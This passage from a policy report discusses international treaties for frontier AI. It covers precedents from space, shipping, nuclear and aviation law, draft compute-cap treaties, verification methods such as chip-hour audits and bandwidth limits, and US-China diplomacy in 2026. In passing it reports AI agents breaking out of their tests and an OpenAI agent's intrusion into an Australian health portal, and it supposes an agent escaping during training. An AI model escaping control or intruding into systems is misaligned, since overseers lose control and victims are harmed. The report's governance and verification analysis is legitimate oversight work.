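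A joint deal would be difficult because the four governments compete for the same data centres. Singapore, with more investment to offer, may expect better terms if it negotiates alone. A deal for all of ASEAN would be harder because Myanmar is under a US arms embargo and several members have close ties to China. ASEAN's charter lets some members go ahead with an economic commitment before the rest, but only if all members agree first. The four governments could avoid needing that consent by signing an agreement of their own.

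A regional agreement would suit customer checks and records much better than chip licences, because host states can already question their own operators but cannot be confident that their neighbours will ask the same questions. African governments would be bargaining mainly for access to chips. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025 they proposed a $60 billion AI fund, and a buyer with that much money could negotiate for chips and accept inspections in return.

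## Treaty models that give duties to particular states

In several industries where private companies can cause harm abroad, governments have agreed by treaty which state is responsible for them. Each treaty bases a state's duty on a link between the state and the activity, such as the registration of a ship. The AI supply chain has similar links, because a training run has a host state, and the developer and the cloud company each have a home state. The older treaties show how well such links work when companies have a reason to avoid them.

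| Activity | Link to a state | Duty | Who checks | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | The "appropriate" state for the company; the launching state | Authorise and supervise; pay for damage | Mostly other states, after damage | No definition of "appropriate" |
| Shipping | Registration (the flag) | Control safety, crew and pollution | Inspectors in foreign ports | Owners pick lenient flags |
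| Seabed mining | Nationality or control of the company | Sponsor it and bind it by law | International Seabed Authority | States outside the treaty |
| Nuclear material | Territory, jurisdiction or control | Account for all of it | International inspectors | Undeclared material |
| Weapons-related exports | Territory | Pass and enforce controls | A UN committee that reads reports | Weak enforcement |
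| Aviation | Registration of the aircraft; licensing of the airline | Certify aircraft, crews and airlines | International audits and other states | Errors by a trusted regulator |

### Space: authorisation and liability

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states answer for private companies more directly than any other treaty in the table. Under Article VI, a state is responsible for its "national activities" in space even if a company carries them out, and the company needs "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". If a treaty had applied the same rule to AI, Australia could have held the United States responsible for the OpenAI agent's intrusion without showing that a US agency had ordered it. Australia would still have had to prove that the intrusion broke a rule of international law.

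The Liability Convention of 1972 adds a duty for launching states to pay for damage on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. A state is a launching state if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If there are several launching states, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

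The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state, so a company can avoid control by either of two candidate states. In January 2018 the Californian start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites from India on an Indian rocket, although the US communications regulator had refused permission. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case. For AI, the equivalent precaution would be to require a cloud company to see the developer's licence before starting a run.

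Liability would be harder to apply to AI, because a victim may never learn which model wrote a piece of malicious code or who was running that copy of the model. Canada, by contrast, knew whose satellite had fallen on its territory.

### Ships: what happens when owners choose the state

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the state whose flag a ship flies must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over it. The convention also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. But in the *M/V Saiga* case of 1999, the Law of the Sea Tribunal held that the lack of such a link does not entitle other states to refuse to recognise a ship's registration. Owners can therefore choose among flags, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have more than 40% of the world's tonnage on their registers. Some of these registries are competently run, but an owner who dislikes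 one state's rules can re-register a ship in another state with little more than paperwork.

Governments responded by assigning checks to states that shipowners cannot avoid as easily. Since 1982, a group of mostly European maritime authorities has inspected foreign ships in port, detained unsafe ones and published each flag state's record. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits flag states but cannot punish them. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the IMO's audit findings still matter because ports can turn ships away or hold them for costly inspections.

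Port inspections do little about ships that never need to enter a port with strict checks. Old tankers carrying sanctioned oil under obscure or false flags trade mostly with places that make few checks. An AI developer that does not want customers in strict countries would be just as hard for those countries to regulate by controlling access to their markets.

### Seabed mining: what a sponsor must do

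A company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a sponsoring state. The sponsor is the company's state of nationality. If another member state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. The second sponsorship requirement was meant to stop companies from hiding behind a subsidiary, but in practice the Authority has accepted a single sponsor for subsidiaries with foreign parents.

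The small island state of Nauru sponsored such a subsidiary and then worried that an accident could cost more than it could ever pay. Its questions led to a 2011 advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal. The Chamber held that a sponsor does not guarantee the company's good behaviour, but must take reasonable steps to secure it. It then spelled out those steps:

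- pass laws that bind the company, since a contract with it is not enough
- enforce them through the state's own officials
- apply a precautionary approach where the science is uncertain
- make sure the company assesses the environmental impact

A sponsor that has done all this does not have to pay if the company causes damage anyway. The Chamber accepted that this could leave victims without compensation and suggested a trust fund. It also held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same duties, because otherwise companies would look for sponsors "of convenience".

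Seabed sponsorship is the most useful precedent for AI because a state can read a list of its duties before it agrees to become a sponsor. The due diligence rule in general international law leaves governments arguing about what "reasonable steps" are.

But the system binds only states that have joined the convention, and the United States never has. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Within days, The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied for a licence.

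### Nuclear material and weapons-related exports

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, each state runs its own accounting system. Plant operators measure the material that arrives, leaves and remains, the state reports the figures, and inspectors check them against the material. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that 8 kg of plutonium could be enough for a bomb.

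Accounting works only for declared material. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its safeguarded facilities, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Trager and colleagues describe how the IAEA then began to consider evidence from national intelligence services. The NPT also does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept safeguards. An AI treaty on the same pattern would subject Malaysia to inspections but exempt the United States and China.

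Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) imposed duties on every UN member at once, without ratification, because the Council acted under its binding powers. Each member must keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups and control the export, transit and financing of related goods. The Council adopted the resolution soon after a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan was exposed. A Malaysian company had made centrifuge parts for the network, and Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control law at the time. Malaysia filled that gap with the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which the government now uses for AI chips.

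A UN committee reads states' reports on what they have done but does not carry out inspections. By 2022, a few states had not filed a first report. The resolution shows that the Council can create a worldwide duty within months, though only if none of its five permanent members vetoes it.

### Aviation: the right to refuse

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the state where an aircraft is registered certifies that it is fit to fly. Other states must accept the certificate if it meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and can refuse it otherwise. ICAO audits governments' safety systems, but most of the pressure to comply comes from national regulators. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States.

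In November 2019, for example, the FAA found that Malaysia's aviation regulator fell short of ICAO standards. Malaysian airlines could continue existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the country's rating almost three years later. The FAA imposed this limit without having to take over the supervision of Malaysian aircraft.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of this improvement, so the figures cannot show how much the legal system contributed.

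The arrangement depends on trust in the home regulator. The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees, and other countries largely relied on the FAA's approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. A similar right to refuse a frontier model would matter most when the developer's home regulator is too close to the company.

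### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues want to apply the aviation and shipping approach to AI. Their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators meet them. It would not normally inspect developers, because governments would fear that inspectors might pass a company's methods to its rivals. The plan covers only civilian AI. Trager, Kreps and Harack say in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that military and intelligence systems need a separate approach.

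To be certified, a country might have to require three kinds of licence:

1. For each frontier model, above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. The developer would submit its training plans to the regulator in advance, and someone would assess the risks.
2. For each company that trains models with more than a certain amount of compute. It would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before.
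3. For each large data centre, for example one with more than 1,000 AI chips. It could not serve unlicensed developers or projects, and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

The third licence goes well beyond the American rule on rented chips, which depends on who the customer is. Under this licence, the Johor data centre would have to turn away any unlicensed developer, whether Chinese, Canadian or Malaysian.

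Certified countries would refuse to import products that involve AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Members would then have to punish violators to keep their own certificates, whereas most treaties rely on somebody finding the political will to punish a violator. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. They also warn that if one or two big markets left, others might follow until the system collapsed.

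The import ban would be easy to apply to direct access to a model, because a regulator can see who is selling it. It would be nearly impossible to enforce for ordinary goods, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car door. The chip ban is more practical, since the exporting states already license chip sales.

### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

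*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that build on each other. First, each government would regulate its own developers, initially requiring notices and risk assessments before large training runs and perhaps later requiring prior approval. Second, an International AI Agency would harmonise these rules, check that countries follow them and help spread the benefits of AI. It would monitor companies and data centres directly, and might eventually inspect them.

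The third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would supply the pressure. It follows Article III of the NPT, under which suppliers may export nuclear material only under safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the latest AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Belfield would build up to this in four steps:

1. Chipmakers and buyers enter each chip and each transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
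2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder answers for it.
3. Chips carry security features that make theft harder or limit how owners can use them.
4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the system.

The threat should work because chips age quickly, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield expects states to be unwilling to supply a "compute haven" that attracts business by having no rules, as a tax haven does. The fourth institution is a project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train frontier models.

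The United States has since adopted a one-sided version of the chips agreement. Its November 2026 rule ties licences for Malaysia and four other countries to their governments' conduct. BIS sets the criteria, which concern diversion to China more than the safety of training. Under Belfield's plan, Malaysia would know the standard in advance, and an agency outside the US government would decide whether Malaysia had met it.

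Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the most compute, with training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if this assumption proved false, and Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models have already weakened it. Even so, access to chips would remain valuable, because a company needs many of them to run a model for millions of users or carry out thousands of experiments.

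### Draft treaties that would cap training

Other drafts would forbid large training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains one of the first. Under Article II, "Each State Party undertakes to prohibit the civilian or military development" of AI systems above a threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP. The ban also covers possessing and using such systems. States would regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, report where their large concentrations of chips are, and test whether they could halt a dangerous training run in progress. They would negotiate an inspection agency later.

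The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles. In Article IV, each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits:

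| Training compute | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Each state would also have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. The American threshold for rented chips is about 47 times higher. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at high efficiency would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster below the limit would be of little use for a banned training run.

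An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Taiwan makes most of the chips but could not easily sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest following its nuclear arrangements, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a related text whose authors describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". Under Article I, each party must "prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV would let the council approve exceptions by a two-thirds majority. It would also require the inspection agency to keep information about declared training runs to itself unless the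 agency found a violation. Scher and colleagues would instead share that information with the United States and China, which are unlikely to rely on an agency's word alone.

In the running example, the firm's training run on 2,000 H100s in Johor would pass 10^24 FLOP after about 15 days at 40% utilisation. Malaysia would have to stop the run because it takes place on Malaysian territory, and so would China because it has jurisdiction over the parent company. Neither draft specifies which of them must act first. Singapore's position is less clear, because the cloud company supplies the chips but arguably does not "conduct" the training.

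A flat ban spares officials from judging whether a particular run is safe. But Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, lose the United States its lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could also use targeted cyber or military force against a project as a last resort. The legal basis for that clause is weak, because the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and a treaty cannot remove that protection from a state that never signed it.

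### A rule for the authorising state

A less drastic treaty could allow large training runs but make one state answerable for each. In plain words, such a rule might read:

1. Nobody may start a training run above 10^25 FLOP until the authorising state has approved it. The total includes every site and every supplier.
2. The authorising state is the developer's home state. If people or companies from another member state control the developer, that state must also agree. If the home state has not joined the treaty, the member hosting the largest share of the run must either take over the role or forbid the run.
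3. The authorising state must review the safety and security plan, supervise the run, and continue to supervise the model after training ends.
4. Each host state must stop unauthorised runs on its territory. It may also halt its share of an authorised run if it sees a danger, and must then tell the authorising state at once.
5. A cloud company's home state must make the company ask for proof of authorisation before it supplies any customer with more than 10^24 FLOP for training. A customer whose whole run will stay below 10^25 FLOP can sign a statement to that effect instead.
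6. Members may refuse chips to a state that neglects these duties, and may refuse models trained under its authority.

The home state comes first because its power over the developer does not depend on where the chips are. A host state can see only the part of a training run that takes place on its territory, and a developer can move to another host state more easily than it can change its ultimate owner.

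Suppose the Chinese-owned firm plans a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days and divides it among three countries. It uses its own chips in China and rents the rest from the Singapore company.

| Site | H100s or equivalent | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 1,950 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Malaysia | 1,625 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Singapore | 1,300 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |

No country hosts as much as 10^25 FLOP. The Singapore company can add up the compute at its two sites, but the total is only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If each government counted only the compute on its own territory, the run would not need a licence. This is a realistic way to evade a limit, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one.

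Under the rule, the firm needs approval from China. The Singapore company has to ask for proof because it is supplying more than 10^24 FLOP. If the firm signed a false statement that the whole run would stay below the limit, Singapore could bring the kind of fraud charge it has already brought over server sales. Malaysia would only have to check that its data centre had an authorisation or a statement on file, not work out what the firm was training.

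If an agent escaped during training, any of the three governments could cut the power at its site. The run would probably stall, at least until the developer rearranged the work, but copies of the model at the other sites would survive. China, as the authorising state, would have to make sure the developer shut down those copies too.

The rule works less well if China stays outside the treaty. Malaysia hosts more of the chips than any other member, so it would have to supervise a company whose staff, plans and remaining chips are in China. Forbidding the run would be wiser. The firm could then move the rented part to a country that had not joined, and members could respond only by refusing it chips and customers.

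A training run by Google DeepMind in Texas would involve fewer countries but be harder to control. The United States would be the host state, the cloud owner's state and a home state. Britain, DeepMind's other home state, might also have a say, depending on how the treaty treated companies with two home states. If an American developer had no such ties, no other government would have a say. Foreign governments could refuse the finished model, as China refused the 737 MAX, but that would not protect them from a model that escaped before release.

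### Is AI too unlike uranium?

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that software, unlike uranium, is easy to copy. Belfield replies that training a model still requires expensive, visible equipment. Chip supply is also more concentrated than nuclear supply. Many steps of the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

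That answers the objection for training, but not for finished models, because inspectors cannot count the copies of published weights. Training is also becoming easier to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink. After five years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^21, which, by their figures, 16 H100s could do in three days.

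Their solution is to restrict research into more efficient training, which they estimate involves thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide. Governments have kept nuclear weapons research secret for decades, so this is conceivable. But machine learning is taught at universities everywhere, and a duty to police research in the field would be far more intrusive than a duty to license data centres. A treaty that allowed large training runs could rely on lower thresholds and regular reviews instead, though smaller developers would eventually escape oversight.

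### States that cannot do the work

Malaysia cannot yet identify who is importing Nvidia chips, so a treaty requiring it to evaluate frontier models would produce little more than formal compliance. If home states were responsible for the hardest work, most of it would fall to the United States and China. Host states would keep the simpler job of checking authorisations.

For countries that need more help, Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies as a paid or subsidised service, while the government keeps the power to punish them. Aviation offers a precedent. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it sent experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, and Kyrgyzstan fixed the problems. Exempting poorer countries would be a mistake, for the reason the Seabed Chamber gave. If Malaysia had lighter duties than Singapore, for example, developers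 would have a reason to move there.

### Powerful states that stay out

The United States has stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, and the NPT exempts the states with the most dangerous weapons. Belfield expects an AI agency to begin with American allies and without China, while the MIRI draft cannot work unless both the United States and China join. Bernabei and colleagues write that newer AI powers such as France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates may resist an American-led system that limits their own industries.

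One reply is that minds can change quickly after a frightening accident. In the meantime, MIRI proposes that states first jointly promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, and then give advance notice of large training runs. But treaties are slow even when governments are frightened. As Bernabei and colleagues recount, eleven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and the founding of the IAEA.

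Trager and colleagues rely on trade instead. A small group of states could start, and others would join to keep their access to the group's markets. That should work on Malaysia, as the FAA's downgrade did, but it is much less likely to work on the United States. A group that banned American models and cloud services would lose access to the best AI and most of the world's rented compute, and the US government could retaliate by withholding chips.

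The NPT's history is a more encouraging precedent than its exemptions. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it during the Cold War because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China might both want to stop criminals or small states from training dangerous models. That shared interest could be enough for a treaty on chips and rented compute, but it would not persuade either country to let the other inspect its leading laboratories. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council disagree more about AI than they did about nuclear power or aviation, partly because each suspects that inspectors would steal secrets.

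Other governments could still adopt the parts that do not need American or Chinese consent. If the European Union, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore all required proof of authorisation before anyone could rent thousands of chips, a developer would find it much harder to split a training run among them undetected.

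## Checking whether states carry out their duties

A government could join the treaty sketched in the previous section, approve every training run its companies asked for and supervise none of them. Without verification, other members might find out only when a model escaped. States can begin by reporting on their own compliance, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight, and the same is true of self-reporting by governments.

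### What a checker would need to know

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider three things one government might want to verify about another: where its AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether a model's test results are genuine. They assume that a well-resourced state may be trying to cheat, so their estimates are more cautious than a regulator overseeing an ordinary company would need.

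Some duties are much easier to check than others. Auditors could check whether Malaysia stops unauthorised training runs by reading the authorisations on file in Johor, without learning anything about the model. It is harder to check whether the United States or China really supervises a developer, because the paperwork can be complete even if nobody looked at the training run.

Checking where chips are is the most practical first step. Inspectors could visit declared data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests a precedent for AI in China's civil nuclear plants, where international inspectors already work alongside two national agencies. Using signal delay to check chips' location would spare the host these visits, but it depends on chips that resist tampering.

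### Accounting for chip-hours

A checker can find out what the chips are doing by auditing their computing time. Suppose the Johor data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. A training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million chip-hours. The operator must therefore account for at least 14.6 million chip-hours, about two-thirds of the total, to show that it has not hosted an unauthorised run of that size. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for about 97%.

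The checker also has to add up the unexplained hours across sites. Three data centres with 5 million unexplained hours each would all pass separately, but their combined hours could be enough for two hidden runs.

An operator can lie about what a job was, so one remedy is to re-run a sample of the work. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data for each stretch of work. The checker repeats randomly chosen stretches and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. If a forbidden run took up a third of the logged time, checking eight equal stretches would give about a 96% chance of including part of it. If it took up 3%, the checker would need about 100 stretches for a similar chance.

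Re-running a developer's work reveals more about it than any other method, but it requires the developer's code, data and weights. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that all sides trust to keep these secure, which they say would be hard to achieve. Someone would have to build it, and neither the United States nor China would readily accept a data centre full of the other's equipment.

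A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could let a group of, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A model running on the group could still answer questions, because it sends out only a few kilobytes of text at a time. But in an ordinary distributed training run, the groups have to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one update is about 200 gigabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send over a one-gigabit line. On their own, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Better compression of the updates would weaken the limit, so inspectors would have to tighten it over time.

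### Evaluators and test results

A government that receives another country's test results needs to know that the developer tested the model it uses, not a less dangerous version. Chips with confidential computing can help. Both sides approve the test program, which runs in a protected part of the chip. The evaluator sees the scores but not the weights, and can check that the weights match those of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this method soon but doubted that existing chips would withstand an attack by a state. They also warned that the science of evaluation is young, so even a genuine result may not reveal a dangerous ability.

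Evaluators who work inside a company can notice things that test scores don't show, such as whether anyone monitors the AI agents at night. The SAFE AI Act draft would place US government staff inside companies as evaluators. This would help Congress but do little to reassure the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust an American official's certificate. Foreign evaluators would be more convincing to other governments, but they would take home what they learned about the company's methods. Interviews and whistleblower programmes have a similar drawback, though Scher and Thiergart rate them as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims.

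The table compares the methods. The readiness estimates mostly follow Scher and Thiergart and are more than a year old.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations | What a state admits to having | Usable now | Numbers and sites of chips |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips exist and stay put | Usable now, with access | Layout and capacity of data centres |
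| Re-running a sample | Whether declared jobs are the real ones | Needs a data centre all sides trust | Code, data and weights, if security fails |
| Bandwidth limits | That a cluster cannot usefully join a large run | Small changes to existing technology | Physical access, but no code |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip's work matches the declaration | Under two years to design and test one version | Little, if the device is sound |
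| Protected evaluations | How a particular model performs | Simple versions first; doubtful against states | Test results |
| Evaluators inside companies | How staff run and test models | Usable now, with access | Potentially everything the evaluator sees |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Governments that wanted checks in 2027 would therefore have to let inspectors into their buildings. If they waited for better devices, they could reveal less, but they would have no checks in the meantime.

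*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Its Chinese and Western co-authors describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, inspectors and resident evaluators belong to oversight, cryptographic records to proof, and devices built into chips or data centres to infrastructure. The co-authors say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

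Cryptography could let states check each other while revealing fewer secrets. Lawfare explains that one country can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without showing the data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong makes a similar case for records that reveal nothing about a model's weights. So the idea has supporters in both the United States and China. But a proof about one model cannot rule out a second model in another building, so whoever is checking would still need to know where the chips are.

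Whoever collects the declarations also becomes a target for attacks. Global News (2026) reported on 3 December that an apparent attack on Canadian government systems had affected some 125,000 documents in an online export-control system. An international register of AI chips would be an even more attractive target.

### The institutions on offer

The leaders of Finland and Norway initiated a joint call for control of frontier models, which 20 countries and the European Union issued on 21 September 2026. They want mandatory safety testing and shared incident reporting (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight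 of AI*, 2026).

The statement is not binding, and the countries that matter most are missing. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that neither the United States nor China took part and that Singapore was the only Asian country that did. Of the states in the running example, only Singapore and the Netherlands took part. Britain, France, Japan and India were also absent at the launch, according to Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, though other countries can still sign. The signatories could create an institution without the United States and China, but it would have no right to enter the leading laboratories.

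Canada, which signed the statement, has also proposed a "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The G20 set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor the financial system and make recommendations. The FSB's members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. They review one another's work, but the FSB's recommendations are not legally binding.

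The FSB is an attractive model because governments could copy it without negotiating a treaty. But its members already have national regulators that can demand figures from banks. The United States has no comparable regulator for frontier AI, so its delegate to a technology board might have little to report. Governments may also never set up the board. On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it was needed "very quickly" but, according to Global News, did not directly answer whether they would create it.

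The EU has signed the UN statement, takes part in the G7 and is a member of the G20. The G7's main product so far is a 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. Since 2025 companies have been able to report on how they apply the code through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but both the code and the reports are voluntary. The United States has lately taken the lead in these forums. President Trump discussed American-led global standards with AI executives at the G7 in June, and his commerce secretary led the AI discussion at a G20 ministers' meeting in September, according to Axios. The EU can enforce the AI Act on companies that sell in Europe, but these forums give it no way to check how the US government supervises those companies.

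The UN's independent scientific panel on AI publishes reports but has no inspectors. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked a high-level Security Council meeting on 23 September for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification.

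China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but it did not join a statement calling for that kind of institution. It has also objected to a declaration that the United States signed in November with nine partners, including Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration aims to keep sensitive AI technology from hostile actors, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson called such groups closed "small circles". The partners plan a working group that covers AI security, but they have not announced that they will check one another's laboratories.

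### Why the United States refuses

The day after the 20 countries published their statement, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He objects partly because of who would be in charge and partly because the United States is ahead. He put its lead over China at a year or more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him explaining the reluctance to cooperate more closely: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

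After the November summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Washington seems willing to agree to limited measures with Beijing but not to answer to an international body.

The argument has some force against inspections, because a Chinese inspector in an American laboratory could learn methods worth far more than the assurance the United States got in return. It is weaker against a count of chips or a sealed test result, which would reveal little about how a company trains its models. Being ahead also does not prevent accidents, and in 2026 American companies' agents broke out of their tests. The United States is less protective of other countries' sovereignty than of its own. Its officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore, and its licence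 rule ties Malaysia's chip supply to cooperation with BIS.

### The dialogue with China

The bilateral talks go back to the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes that round as part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

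Bessent raised expectations on 10 November by saying that the US and China would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC about the clearest result, an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence") reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

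Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an officer who takes two seconds or less to approve each target a machine suggests is still "involved", and no foreign inspector will be there to observe.

Chip controls seem to have stayed off the agenda. BIS had announced its rule on rented chips three days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. But chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the talks, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Keeping chips separate from safety probably made safety easier to discuss, but it also meant that neither side could offer or demand anything on chips in return for safety commitments.

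Taiwan's United Daily News reported that officials would hold a separate round on AI on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced any results. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. This would be useful work for technical staff even if their leaders never agreed on a treaty.

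### Reports at home before alerts abroad

A government can warn another about an incident only if it knows one has happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to alert each other.

The June breach of Australia's health portal shows why a hotline between governments depends on company reporting. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have carried no warning unless the company had told US officials. If OpenAI had been required to report to Washington within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia could have had a warning by about 15 August, almost four weeks sooner but still eight weeks after the break-in.

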